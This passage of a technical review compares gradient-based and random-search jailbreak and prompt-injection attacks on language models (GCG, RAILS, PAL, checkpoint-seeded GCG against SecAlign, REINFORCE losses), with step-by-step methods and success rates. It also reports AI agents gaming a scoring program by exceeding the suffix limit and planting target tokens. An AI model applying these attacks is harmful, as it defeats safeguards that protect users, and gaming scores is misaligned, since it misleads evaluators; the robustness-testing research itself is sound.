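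PEZ, which Wen and colleagues published in 2023, rounds at every step of the search. It keeps a free vector for each position, computes the gradient at the nearest token embedding, and uses that gradient to update the free vector. Athalye and colleagues used the same method, which they called BPDA, to attack defences that round pixel values. But pixel levels are close together, while neighbouring tokens may be far apart in a space with thousands of dimensions. The free vector can therefore drift for many steps without changing the rounded token, then switch to a token where the loss may differ from what the gradient predicted.

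These relaxations can work very well on classifiers. GBDA reduced the accuracy of BERT, a widely used text model, from 95.1% to 2.5% at classifying news by topic. An earlier black-box attack had reduced accuracy to 10.6% on the same task. But GBDA and PEZ did badly at making a chatbot produce one particular phrase, which is a much narrower target than making a classifier choose any wrong label.

### GCG's shortlist and loss check

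Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, treat the estimate as a rough filter. In their standard setting, GCG works as follows:

1. Add a suffix of 20 arbitrary tokens to the user's request.
2. Compute the gradient, and estimate the effect of every possible swap in the suffix.
3. For each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the largest estimated fall in the loss.
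4. Draw 512 swaps at random from the shortlists.
5. Run the model on all 512 altered prompts to find the exact loss of each.
6. Make the swap with the lowest loss, and go back to step 2. Stop after 500 rounds.

In the two-dimensional example, GCG would shortlist B along with A and C, compute all three losses, and choose A. HotFlip would choose B.

Steps 4 to 6 use no gradients, so they are a black-box search that needs only the probabilities the model assigns to the target phrase. Over a full run, GCG makes 500 backward passes and 256,000 exact loss checks. At each step, the gradient narrows about 640,000 possible swaps to 5,120. GCG then draws a random batch from these and uses exact loss checks to find the best swap. It makes that swap even if the loss rises, which can help it escape a local optimum.

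A batch of 512 has only about a 10% chance of containing the best swap on the shortlists, but it has a 99% chance of containing at least one of the best 1%, which is apparently good enough over hundreds of rounds.

The sampling matters a great deal. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) recounts that AutoPrompt, an attack from 2020, had already replaced HotFlip's single choice with a shortlist. AutoPrompt also checks exact losses, but it picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. Zou and colleagues compared the methods with the same suffix length and number of rounds, and gave AutoPrompt and GCG the same number of loss checks per round. The table gives percentage success rates over 100 cases. "Exact string" means the model had to output one particular harmful text, and "harmful request" means it had to make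 a reasonable attempt to comply.

| Attack | Vicuna, exact string | Vicuna, harmful request | Llama 2, exact string | Llama 2, harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PEZ | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 3 | 45 |
| GCG | 88 | 99 | 57 | 56 |

AutoPrompt and GCG use the same kind of gradient, so the gap in their success rates comes from which token positions they test. At each step, AutoPrompt checks the loss for candidate tokens at a single position, while GCG spreads its checks over all 20. This raised the rate at which the attack made the model output an exact target string from 25% to 88% on Vicuna, and from 3% to 57% on Llama 2.

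Earlier in 2023, Carlini and colleagues' attacks had rarely succeeded on Vicuna. GBDA did almost as badly in Zou and colleagues' tests, which used different tasks, but GCG could make Vicuna comply with 99 requests out of 100. So Vicuna was easy to break, and the low success rates in the earlier tests were probably due much more to weak searches than to Vicuna's training.

### Replacing the gradient with random proposals

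If GCG's success comes mostly from its loss checks, the attack may not need the gradient. The cleanest test is to fill the shortlist at random and keep everything else the same. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, ran such a test for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in data that a model will read. Their targets were agents, language models that can use tools such as email and calendars. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the planted instruction, for instance by sending an email to the attacker.

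GCG optimised 15 tokens on each side of the instruction for 800 rounds, with 256 loss checks per round. It also discarded token sequences that changed when converted to text and back, a problem that doesn't arise with pixels. On Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, GCG succeeded in about 25% of attempts and the version with random proposals in about 33%. At least one of four runs succeeded in about 50% of cases with GCG and about 67% with random proposals.

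The test covers one small model and two sets of tasks. Each set has 20 cases in the main experiment, so if the test used all 40, the gap between 50% and 67% is about seven cases and could easily be chance. A plain instruction with no optimised tokens succeeds about 25% of the time on one set and almost never on the other, or roughly 12% overall, so some of both attacks' successes needed no search. The result is good evidence that the gradient didn't help much here, but weak evidence that random proposals are better.

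A jailbreak experiment also supports this. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) introduces RAILS, which makes random token swaps, computes the exact loss of each altered suffix, and keeps the best. The basic version succeeded on 42% (±4 points) of requests to Llama 2, compared with 45% (±5 points) for GCG. Both used 20 tokens, about 250,000 loss checks and one final attempt per request.

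The paper's headline figures, 90.2% for RAILS and 43.9% for GCG, are much less useful for judging how much gradients help. The GCG figure comes from earlier work, and RAILS gets up to 20 final attempts per request. The full version of RAILS also changes the loss and how it chooses its final suffixes, and these changes account for most of its lead. In the test with equal numbers of loss checks, these changes raised its success rate from 42% to 78% with a single final attempt.

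These comparisons are fair to GCG because computing its gradient takes one backward pass, which adds little time to 512 forward passes. Random proposals therefore gain almost no extra tries when the two attacks get equal computation. The shortlist calculation also applies to them, so a batch of 512 swaps drawn from all 640,000 has a 99% chance of containing one of the best 1%. A shortlist helps only if its good swaps are better than those.

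Dropping the gradient makes it easier to optimise an attack against several models that split text differently. A gradient over tokens has one entry for each token in a particular model's vocabulary, so an attacker can't simply add the gradients of two such models. RAILS needs only each model's loss on the same text. Nurlanov and colleagues used it to optimise suffixes against several open models at once, then tried them on closed ones. They report success on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 53.5% for suffixes from GCG. On GPT-4 Turbo, the success rates were only 22.0% for RAILS and 19.5% for GCG.

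### Random suffixes with no search

Another experiment seems to show the opposite. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) compared GCG with random suffixes on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. On Qwen2.5-3B, random suffixes succeeded 5.9% of the time and GCG 49.4%. On Llama 2, the rates were 8.1% and 17.2%.

But this baseline draws one suffix per request and uses it unchanged. It computes no losses and never tries to improve the suffix, so it lacks GCG's search as well as its gradient. Ciosek and colleagues say so, and use the baseline only to check that arbitrary text isn't enough. The table compares it with the experiments that kept the loss check. Success rates are percentages and can be compared only within a row, because the requests, budgets and judges differ between rows.

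| Experiment | Model | What replaced GCG's proposals | Success without gradient | Success of GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Random swaps, exact loss check | about 33 | about 25 |
| Nurlanov and colleagues | Llama 2 | Random swaps, exact loss check | 42 | 45 |
| Ciosek and colleagues | Llama 2 | One random suffix, no search | 8.1 | 17.2 |
| Ciosek and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | One random suffix, no search | 5.9 | 49.4 |

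Some baselines fall between these designs. RandomToken, from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), replaces the whole suffix with new random tokens in every round and stops if the model errs. It gets many tries but can't build on a suffix that almost worked. A tester who reads that GCG "beats random search" needs to know which of these designs it beat.

Ciosek and colleagues' main experiment is more informative about gradients than their random baseline. They trained a linear formula to predict the gradient from the model's internal values, which avoids the backward pass, and used the prediction to fill GCG's shortlist. The attack with predicted gradients succeeded 50.9% of the time on Qwen2.5-3B and 19.4% on Llama 2, slightly more than with real ones. The predictions may have been good, or the loss check may have made up for bad ones. They didn't run a version with random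 proposals, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

### When the gradient does help

The best evidence that gradients are useful comes from attempts to improve them. Each block in a language model adds the result of a calculation to a copy of its input, so the gradient has two parts, one that flows back through the calculation and one through the copy. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, found that these parts often point in opposite directions. When they halved the part from the calculation and left the rest of GCG unchanged, the attack's success rate on Llama 2 rose from 38% to 62%.

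When they weakened the part that came through the copy instead, success fell to zero. RAILS reached 42% on the same model with random swaps, though on different requests. A bad shortlist can evidently be worse than none, because it keeps good swaps out of the batch and the loss check can only select from that batch. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the gradient is irrelevant.

With a second change to the gradient, the attack made Llama 2 begin its answer with the exact target phrase for 87% of requests, compared with 54% for ordinary GCG. GCG had exposed the weakness of ARCA and GBDA, but its own recall for this failure was at most 62% (54/87), since suitable suffixes existed for at least 87% of the requests.

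A better shortlist also seems to matter most when the attacker can check only a few swaps. The *Faster-GCG* attack combines its distance penalty with a preference for higher-ranked candidates and a record of suffixes it has already tried. On Llama 2, its average harmfulness rating was 66.0% with 64 loss checks per round, compared with 58.2% for GCG. With 512 checks, the ratings were 67.2% and 65.5%. This pattern would explain why random proposals did so well in the other experiments, which used at least 256 checks per round.

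GCG and its random version both change one token at a time, so they can miss a suffix that works only if two particular tokens appear together, when either one alone raises the loss. Better gradients won't fully fix this. Twenty positions and 32,000 tokens allow about 195 billion pairs of swaps, far too many to check. The search sometimes accepts a swap that raises the loss, so it may still find the right pair, but only by chance.

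### Choosing a few pixels

Images raise the same problem when the attacker may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Although the new colours can vary continuously, the choice of which pixels to change is discrete. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so there are about 3 × 10^23 ways to choose ten of them.

PGD can handle a limit on the number of changed pixels by changing every pixel a little and then undoing all but the largest changes. But the gradient it follows predicts only the effect of small changes, and a pixel in this kind of attack may go from black to white. Suppose that the loss rises by 3 per unit of brightness at pixel A but levels off after 0.1 units, and rises by 1 per unit at pixel B across the full 0.8 units available. Changing A can then add 0.3 to the loss, while changing B can add 0.8. If the attacker may change only one pixel, following the gradient leads to choosing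 A because its slope is steeper, even though changing B would raise the loss more.

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used random search instead. The attack starts with a random set of pixels in extreme colours, repeatedly swaps some for others, and keeps each swap that brings the model closer to an error. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it succeeded more often than every attack in the comparison, including gradient-based ones. A tester who relied on the gradient attacks of the time would therefore have overstated robustness to changes in a few pixels.

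Some of that gap came from the design of those gradient attacks. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2024) responded with Sparse-PGD, which stores the new colours separately from the scores that determine which pixels to change, and updates both with gradients. A pixel that drops out of the chosen set can return later because Sparse-PGD keeps its score. Even so, Zhong and colleagues recommend running Sparse-PGD together with a black-box attack for a reliable test.

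### Tables whose entries must obey rules

Many models read rows of a table, such as loan applications or records of network traffic. Some entries must be whole numbers or come from a short list, and others depend on each other. For example, a $12,000 loan repaid over 36 months without interest has a monthly payment of about $333. A gradient step might lower the payment to $320 but leave the amount and the term alone. No real application could contain that row, so it lies outside the allowed set. If the attacker makes the row consistent again by lowering the loan to $11,520, the total change is no longer the one the gradient indicated, and the model's score may move the other way. If a step changes the term from 36 months to 36.4, rounding returns it to 36.

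Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, compared gradient and evolutionary searches under such rules. Their gradient attack, CAPGD, adjusts its own step size and repairs rows that break a rule. It reduced accuracy by up to 81 points more than earlier gradient attacks, so a better gradient search could find much of what those attacks had missed.

The evolutionary attack, MOEVA, favours altered rows that come closest to being misclassified, stay near the original and break the fewest rules. Simonetto and colleagues also combined the two attacks, running the less compute-intensive gradient attack first and then MOEVA on the rows where that attack failed. They tested five kinds of model on four datasets, and the combination was the strongest attack in 17 of the 20 settings.

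In the most extreme setting, the combination reduced accuracy by 96.1 points more than CAPGD alone, so the gradient attack had missed nearly all the failures. The largest shortfall for MOEVA alone was 21.9 points, so the gradient attack sometimes found failures on about a fifth of the rows where the evolutionary search had found none. Running the gradient attack first also made the combination up to five times faster than MOEVA.

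## How budgets and starting points change the result

A gradient attack that misses a failure may have stopped too soon, started in a bad place or used poor settings. None of these faults shows that gradients lead away from the failure. In the example with two hills, extra steps would never have helped the search that started at z = 7.2, while a search that started at 8.2 needed only one step.

A tester can investigate why an attack failed by repeating it with one thing changed. If the attack now succeeds, it could reach the model failure all along. If no change helps, the attack may be unable to reach the failure, or the tester may not have tried the right change. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) compares budgets of one and 100 queries for two attacks on a defended Llama-3.1-8B. The larger budget raised the success rate from 4.7% to 67.0% for an attack that searched through code-based versions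 of harmful requests, but by only 3 percentage points for an attack that altered individual characters.

### What counts as equal effort

Some attacks use far more computation per step than others, so two attacks run for the same number of steps can have very different compute budgets. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures budgets in arithmetic operations instead. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token.

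Ehghaghi and colleagues compared GCG, a gradient-based attack, with JailBroken, which puts the request into a randomly chosen template, such as a role-play. One step of either attack produces one answer, which a second model then judges, so the steps count equally if the budget is measured in answers. But a GCG step also tests 128 altered prompts and computes a gradient, which they count as three extra runs of the model.

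Suppose the altered prompt has 100 tokens, the answer has 250, the judge processes 2,000, and the judge is as large as the target model. A GCG step then processes 131 × 100 + 250 + 2,000 = 15,350 tokens. A JailBroken step processes 2,250, so a GCG step takes 6.8 times as much compute. If a person judges the answers, the totals are 13,350 tokens for GCG and 250 for JailBroken, and a GCG step takes 53 times as much compute.

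In the experiments, GCG ran for at most ten steps, while Zou and colleagues ran it for 500. GCG needed 2.4 times as many operations as JailBroken to succeed on half of the requests to Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 17.5 times as many on the 7-billion-parameter version. On Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded on 36% of requests, compared with 98% for PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt. Because GCG had so few steps, that gap is only weak evidence of what a full run would find.

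*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures budgets for black-box attacks in calls to the target model, and records calls to the attacker's own model separately. It argues against using operations as the main unit because outsiders can't count them inside a commercial model, and because the provider may suspend an account that keeps sending harmful requests. The ranking of attacks can still change with the size of the budget. With five calls to Llama-3.1-8B, TAP, which uses a language model to propose prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests, while Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the prompt, succeeded on 43.5%. With 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

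The best way to use a budget can also depend on the unit it is measured in. Suppose an attacker sends N altered prompts and collects M answers to each. If only the number of answers is limited, every answer should come from a new prompt, as *Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows, because a second answer to a bad prompt will probably fail too. But the model has to process each new prompt once, and it can reuse that work for further answers. If processing a prompt takes r times as much compute as producing an answer, the total compute is N(r + M), measured in answers. In a statistical model fitted to attack results, the best M is 4.3 when r = 1 and 9.1 when r = 4.

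The price of an attack search also depends on the hardware and the code. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) presents a software library of text attacks and compares its version of GCG with an older program. Both ran 500 steps with the same settings and reached almost the same average loss, but the new program took about 60 minutes and the old one about 149. On hardware rented by the hour, the old program would cost about 2.5 times as much to run.

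Some benchmarks don't equalise budgets. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) keeps each attack's published settings, because a common budget could push a method away from the conditions it was designed for. It also reports the average number of tokens per query alongside the success rate. Keeping the published settings makes sense for checking whether published results can be reproduced, but it is less useful for finding out which search misses more failures.

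### Fourteen attacks under the same limit

Ben-Tov and Sharif also ran 14 attacks on four open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters. Each attack searched for a 20-token suffix for each of 15 harmful requests, using three random seeds per request. Each run was limited to 3 × 10^17 operations, about as many as one standard GCG run uses. For each of the 180 combinations of model, request and seed, they ranked the attacks from 1 (lowest loss) to 14, then averaged each attack's ranks.

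| Attack | What guides the choice of swaps | Candidates per step | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Gradient | 128 | about 3 |
| MAC | Gradient, averaged over recent steps | 256 | about 3.5 |
| GCG | Gradient | 512 | about 4.5 |
| RAL | Random numbers | 32 | about 5 |

RAL is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient, so PAL's lead over it is the most direct evidence here that gradients help. The gradient isn't the only difference, though, because RAL also tests a quarter as many candidates per step and can take about four times as many steps on the same budget. HotFlip, which uses its gradient estimates without checking them, came last.

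Some of these gaps could be chance. Ben-Tov and Sharif used the Nemenyi test, which treats two attacks as different only if their mean ranks are further apart than the critical difference:

$$\mathrm{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}} = 3.35\sqrt{\frac{14 \times 15}{6 \times 180}} \approx 1.48.$$

Here k is the number of attacks and N is the number of tasks. The constant q is set so that, if all 14 attacks were equally good, the chance of any pair differing by more than this would be 5%.

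By this test, PAL is better than GCG and RAL. The test doesn't separate PAL from MAC, MAC from GCG, or GCG from RAL. GCG and RAL may still differ, but 180 tasks are too few to tell which is better. A significant gap can also be small in practice. An attack that beat its closest rival by 0.001 in loss on every task would finish a full rank ahead.

The critical difference may also be too low. Its formula treats the 180 tasks as independent, but three seeds for the same request and model probably give similar rankings. With 60 independent tasks, the critical difference would be 2.56, which is larger than any gap in the table.

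The ranking of attacks at 10^17 operations was almost the same as at the full limit, with a correlation of 0.98, but at 10^16 the correlation was only 0.58. PAL came first and HotFlip last at every limit. BEAST and AdvDecoding, which build the suffix one token at a time, ranked higher on small budgets than on large ones. They are designed to stop once the suffix is complete, which takes less than a tenth of the full limit, so their final ranks partly reflect unused budget.

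Ben-Tov and Sharif took most settings from the original papers and didn't tune them for each model, so their ranking compares the attacks as published. Such settings can affect an attack's rank. PAL, which is GCG with small changes to how it samples candidates, placed about one and a half ranks above GCG. By comparison, replacing PAL's gradient with random numbers lowered it by about two ranks.

### Attacks designed by AI agents

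In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) tested how much the published attacks could be improved. They gave AI agents the code and results of 33 existing attacks, and a program that scored new ones under a fixed limit on operations. The agents repeatedly wrote a new search algorithm, tested it and used the result to plan the next. They didn't write the attack text themselves.

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if a 30-token suffix made the model label a harmful request as safe. On 40 requests that the agents had not seen, the best existing attack, an improved version of GCG called I-GCG, succeeded on 47.5%. The best algorithms from two separate runs with Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 75% and 80%. Each method was limited to 3 × 10^17 operations per attack.

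Suitable suffixes therefore existed for at least 80% of the requests, and the recall of I-GCG was at most 59% (47.5/80). Panfilov and colleagues picked the best algorithm from each run by its success rate on these 40 requests, so 80% may overestimate the success rate on new requests. This selection doesn't affect the recall figure, because every success is still a real failure of the model.

A second experiment separated ordinary tuning from the agents' other changes. The task was to make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. An automatic tuning program tried 100 combinations of settings for each of the 25 best existing attacks. For the strongest of these, tuning reduced the average loss on new targets from 4.02 to 2.45. The best algorithm from Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26.

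The agents developed these algorithms on smaller, unrelated models, but the algorithms also worked on a different task, prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist such attacks. The best ones succeeded on all 50 instructions, compared with 82% for the best tuned version of an existing attack.

Most of the improvement came from combining parts of existing attacks and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas mainly helped when a search stopped making progress, for example by replacing some tokens at random. The published gradient attacks had therefore missed many failures that gradient attacks built largely from the same parts could find. Earlier papers that ran a published attack with default settings probably overstated robustness, though this experiment can't show by how much for other models.

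The agents also found ways to lower the loss without improving the search. One lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, tried many random seeds and started new runs from its previous best suffix. This lowered the loss on the request used for development but didn't help on new ones. Another agent, based on GPT-5.5, put the ten target tokens in the starting text, since they fit in the 15-token suffix. Its loss on new targets was only 0.04, but its attack did worse on Meta-SecAlign than the tuned existing attacks. Panfilov and colleagues left this version out of their main comparison.

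### Better starting points

Starting points mattered even more in an audit of two defences against prompt injection, StruQ and SecAlign. Both train a model to follow the user's instructions and ignore any instructions in the data it reads. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) first ran GCG on the undefended model, where it succeeds easily. They then used the resulting suffix as the starting point for the next checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during this training), and repeated this up to the finished model. Neighbouring checkpoints differ only slightly, so a suffix that works on one usually needs few changes to work on the next.

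The table gives success rates in per cent on 50 prompts per model. An attack succeeded if the model followed an injected instruction to print one harmless word. "Equal steps" means ordinary GCG could take as many steps on each prompt as the checkpoint method took in total.

| Defence and model | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, equal steps | GCG with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama-3-8B | 26 | 50 | 100 |
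| StruQ, Mistral-7B | 88 | 90 | 100 |
| StruQ, Qwen2-1.5B | 48 | 52 | 90 |
| SecAlign, Llama-3-8B | 6 | 12 | 88 |
| SecAlign, Mistral-7B | 18 | 22 | 96 |
| SecAlign, Qwen2-1.5B | 32 | 32 | 84 |

On Llama with SecAlign, allowing more steps raised the success rate by 6 points, and the checkpoints added another 76. With equal steps, ordinary GCG had a recall of at most 14% (12/88). It did even worse when Yang and colleagues looked for a single suffix that would work on many prompts. Against SecAlign, its suffixes succeeded on 0% to 3.5% of new prompts from the same dataset, even with equal steps, while suffixes found with checkpoints succeeded on 75% to 90%.

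Simpler changes to the starting point helped much less. On Llama with SecAlign, starting from random text or from repetitions of the target word left the success rate at 6%. Starting from a suffix that had worked on another prompt raised it to 16%. The test with random text allowed restarts, but only after 250 steps without progress, and the total limit was 500 steps. The result is therefore weak evidence of what many restarts would achieve.

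BEAST searches without gradients. On 20 prompts to the same model, it never succeeded when it attacked the finished model directly, but a version adapted to use the checkpoints succeeded on 80%. The usual starting point evidently limited both gradient-based and gradient-free search.

Normally only the developer has the checkpoints, so these success rates don't measure what an ordinary attacker can do. But the suffixes are valid inputs to the finished model, so they count as worst-case failures however the auditor found them. When Yang and colleagues instead approximated the checkpoints by blending the weights of the original and defended models, the attack succeeded on 90% of 20 prompts. A suffix found on one defended Llama model also worked on 63.9% of prompts to a related model, with no access to that model's weights. Suffixes from Mistral and Qwen didn't work on that related model.

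Some of the original confidence in these defences came from a testing mistake. The code calculated GCG's loss with one prompt format but measured success with another. For Mistral, the published attack success rates were 1% against SecAlign and 15% against StruQ. Yang and colleagues measured 18% and 88% with the same 500 steps.

### Many short runs or one long run

A tester who can't find a better starting point can still split the budget into shorter runs. Suppose one 500-step run succeeds 44% of the time. Ten independent 50-step runs will do equally well if each succeeds only 5.6% of the time, because 1 − 0.944^10 is about 0.44. Short runs are a good choice when a search makes most of its progress early and then gets stuck, but not when every successful run needs hundreds of steps.

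Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, tested a compromise on Llama-2-7B. Their method starts ten GCG runs from the same suffix but with different random choices of swaps, and stops each after 30 updates. It then continues the four most promising runs for 50 updates each, for a total of 500. They wanted one suffix that works on many requests, so they optimised it on 20 requests and tested it on 200. The average success rate rose from 43.7% for ordinary GCG to 78.7%.

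Part of this gain came from a new rule for choosing between suffixes. GCG normally picks the suffix with the lowest average loss, but a low average can hide a few requests on which the suffix does badly. The new rule is also based on how many requests have a low loss and how high the loss is on the hardest half. The success rate was 55.0% when Xiao and colleagues used the rule only to pick the four runs to continue, and 65.2% when they used it only to pick the final suffix. They don't report short runs with the old rule at both stages, so the effect of the short runs alone on Llama-2 is unknown.

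One study varied the number of initial runs while keeping the total at 500 updates, and tested the suffixes on seven other models. Several runs generally did better than one. The best number was often around ten, and more runs didn't reliably help, perhaps because they left fewer updates for continuing the good runs.

The method also cut GCG's search time from 471 minutes to 195. Xiao and colleagues attribute the saving to the division into stages, but 500 updates of the same size should need about the same computation however they are divided. The saving may come from how the program schedules the runs. In another set of results, for suffixes optimised on Yi-1.5-9B, GCG rose from 70.5% to 81.0%. These results deserve little weight because, according to the caption, the standard deviations are placeholders.

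### Blind or badly tuned

Bad tuning and bad starting points explain a large share of the failures that gradient attacks are known to have missed in language models. GCG's success rate on a defended model rose from 12% to 88% with the same number of steps, and agents built much stronger attacks mostly from existing parts. Better settings and starting points wouldn't have helped this much if gradient search were unable to find these failures.

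It is less clear that the gradient caused the improvements. The checkpoints helped BEAST, which uses no gradient, about as much as they helped GCG. RAL also uses no gradient, and it did about as well as GCG in the benchmark, much as random swaps had in Hofer and colleagues' prompt-injection tests. However, PAL's lead over RAL suggests that the gradient does help. The agents' work also suggests this, since their best algorithms used gradients even though their library included attacks without them.

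The agents' results also give a reason not to dismiss a type of attack for ranking low in a benchmark. GBDA and PEZ, which search over blends of tokens, did badly in Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark. But the best algorithm that Claude Opus 4.6 produced for random targets was developed from ADC, an attack of the same general type.

Poor tuning can't explain every failure the search misses, since more steps or restarts don't help against a defence that hides the gradient by rounding its inputs. For language models, a fairer test would tune PAL and RAL with equal effort, then run them on the same requests with the same number of operations. If PAL kept its lead, the gradient would be providing useful information, but if RAL caught up, PAL's present advantage would come mostly from its settings.

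## Optimising the wrong target

A search can have good settings and useful gradients and still miss a failure, because optimising its loss does not always bring the failure closer. Pushing a ten-class image classifier's cross-entropy above 2.30 guarantees an error, but no value of the usual jailbreak loss guarantees a harmful answer.

### A loss that scores only the opening

An ideal jailbreak search would maximise the total probability of all harmful answers. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write this as minimising

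$$L_{\text{ideal}}(x) = -\log \sum_{y \in H} p(y \mid x),$$

where x is the prompt and H is the set of all harmful answers to the request. H is far too large to add up. A gradient can't easily pass through a judge's verdict either, because the model writes its answer by choosing one token at a time, and those choices have no slope.

GCG and most similar attacks therefore aim only for an agreeable opening, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. Written out for the opening's tokens, a₁ to aₘ, their loss is

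$$L_{\text{opening}}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(a_i \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1}).$$

If the model gives three opening tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole opening has a probability of 0.36 and the loss, the negative natural log of that probability, is 1.02. This loss is convenient because the attacker knows the opening in advance, so the model doesn't have to write an answer and nobody has to judge one. The loss also has a gradient, unlike a verdict on a whole answer.

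But the loss rewards every answer that begins with the opening, harmful or not, and does not count harmful answers that begin differently. Suppose suffix A makes the opening 60% likely, but the model answers harmfully in 5% of those cases and never when it begins differently. Suffix B makes the opening 1% likely, but the model answers harmfully 30% of the time however it begins. A has a loss of 0.51 and a 3% chance of a harmful answer, while B has a loss of 4.6 and a 30% chance, so the search selects A.

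### Agreeing without answering

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) gives a real example much like suffix A. GCG found a suffix that made Gemma 1.1 7B more than 60% likely to begin with the chosen opening, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly.

Zhu and colleagues labelled 800 answers from GCG attacks by hand and found that about 90% of the attacks failed on each of four models. Attacks that reached a lower loss produced fewer refusals but more answers that stopped after the target opening or were off-topic, vague or sarcastic. The failure rate stayed above 80% even at the lowest losses. They then wrote the opening into the model's answer themselves, which is equivalent to a loss of zero. This eliminated direct refusals but did not raise the success rate much, so a better optimiser alone would not have solved the problem.

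The fixed opening can also be hard to produce. Llama-3 often starts its answers with "Here" but rarely with "Sure", and changing the target to begin with "Here" gave lower losses and more successful attacks.

Zhu and colleagues dealt with both problems by choosing openings for each model and request. They favoured openings that the model was already fairly likely to use and often continued into a complete answer. The table shows the results of GCG with a 20-token suffix as percentages. "Unfaithful" covers the off-topic, vague and sarcastic answers.

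| Model | Opening | Success | Refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Usual | 13.0 | 72.3 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama-2 | Chosen | 24.0 | 70.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3 | Usual | 12.8 | 45.6 | 22.1 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3 | Chosen | 54.6 | 23.7 | 4.1 | 17.5 |
| Gemma-2 | Usual | 11.2 | 4.0 | 17.0 | 67.8 |
| Gemma-2 | Chosen | 42.0 | 17.0 | 6.0 | 35.0 |

On Llama-3, a run with the usual opening therefore had a recall of at most 23% (12.8/54.6). Giving the search more freedom, with 40 tokens instead of 20, didn't help while the target was wrong. On Gemma-2, success fell from 11.2% to 9.5% with the usual opening but rose from 42.0% to 51.0% with the chosen one.

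Zhu and colleagues used the same automated judge to choose the openings and to score the results, so some of the gain may come from openings that suit that judge. The gain also appeared under three other judges, so a fit to the original judge is unlikely to explain most of it.

### Eight changes to one attack

Ben-Tov and Sharif compared eight published ways to improve a jailbreak attack. They kept MAC as the search algorithm and changed one other part at a time. Each version produced 45 suffixes for Gemma-3-12B, from 15 requests and three random seeds. They added each suffix to 100 other harmful requests and averaged a judge's scores, so the results measure how well a suffix works on new requests.

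| Change | Part changed | Median score compared with the basic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Push the target tokens above all others by a margin | Loss | Slightly lower |
| Ignore target tokens that are already likely enough | Loss | Lower |
| Reward the model's attention to the suffix | Loss | Slightly lower |
| Penalise internal activity linked to refusing | Loss | Slightly higher |
| Use the opening of a real answer from a version that complies | Target | Over 1.5 times |
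| Match that version's token probabilities | Target | Over 1.5 times |
| Start from a handwritten jailbreak | Starting point | Over 2 times, but erratic |
| Put the request in a handwritten template | Prompt | Highest |

The version that complies is the same model, altered so it no longer refuses. Its responses address both mismatches because they sound like the original model and lead into a real answer.

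The template's result is weak evidence about the search. The template scored 72% with twenty unoptimised tokens, compared with 2% for the same tokens without it. Optimisation added at most about 6 points.

The conclusion about the loss changes is less certain. When Ben-Tov and Sharif optimised each suffix on ten requests at once, two of the changes (ignoring tokens that were already likely, and rewarding attention) reached about 1.5 times the basic attack's median. Targets from the version that complies still did better, at about 2.9 times that median.

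Among the 14 search algorithms in Ben-Tov and Sharif's main benchmark, those that reached lower losses tended to succeed more often, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This fits with Zhu and colleagues' results if a better search helps for a given target but the target limits how much. The rank correlation doesn't measure how many extra successes a lower loss brings.

### Scoring whole answers

Geisler and colleagues replaced the opening loss with the average score that a judge gives to the model's own answers:

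$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x')}\left[R(y)\right],$$

where R(y) is a harmfulness score between 0 and 1. If the score is an accurate probability that the answer is harmful, this average is the probability of a harmful answer, which is what the tester wants to maximise.

The search still needs a gradient, and a method from reinforcement learning called REINFORCE provides one without needing a slope for the judge:

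1. Collect a few answers to the current prompt.
2. Have the judge score each one.
3. Subtract from each score the average score of the other answers.
4. Change the prompt to make answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average of the other three from each score gives about 0.87, −0.20, −0.33 and −0.33, so the search moves towards the first answer and away from the others. If all four answers score 0, the results are also 0 and the search has no direction to follow. This is common at the start of an attack on a model that refuses. Geisler and colleagues therefore include the usual opening as one of the answers, add a small constant to the averages they subtract, and reuse any harmful answer the model has already produced.

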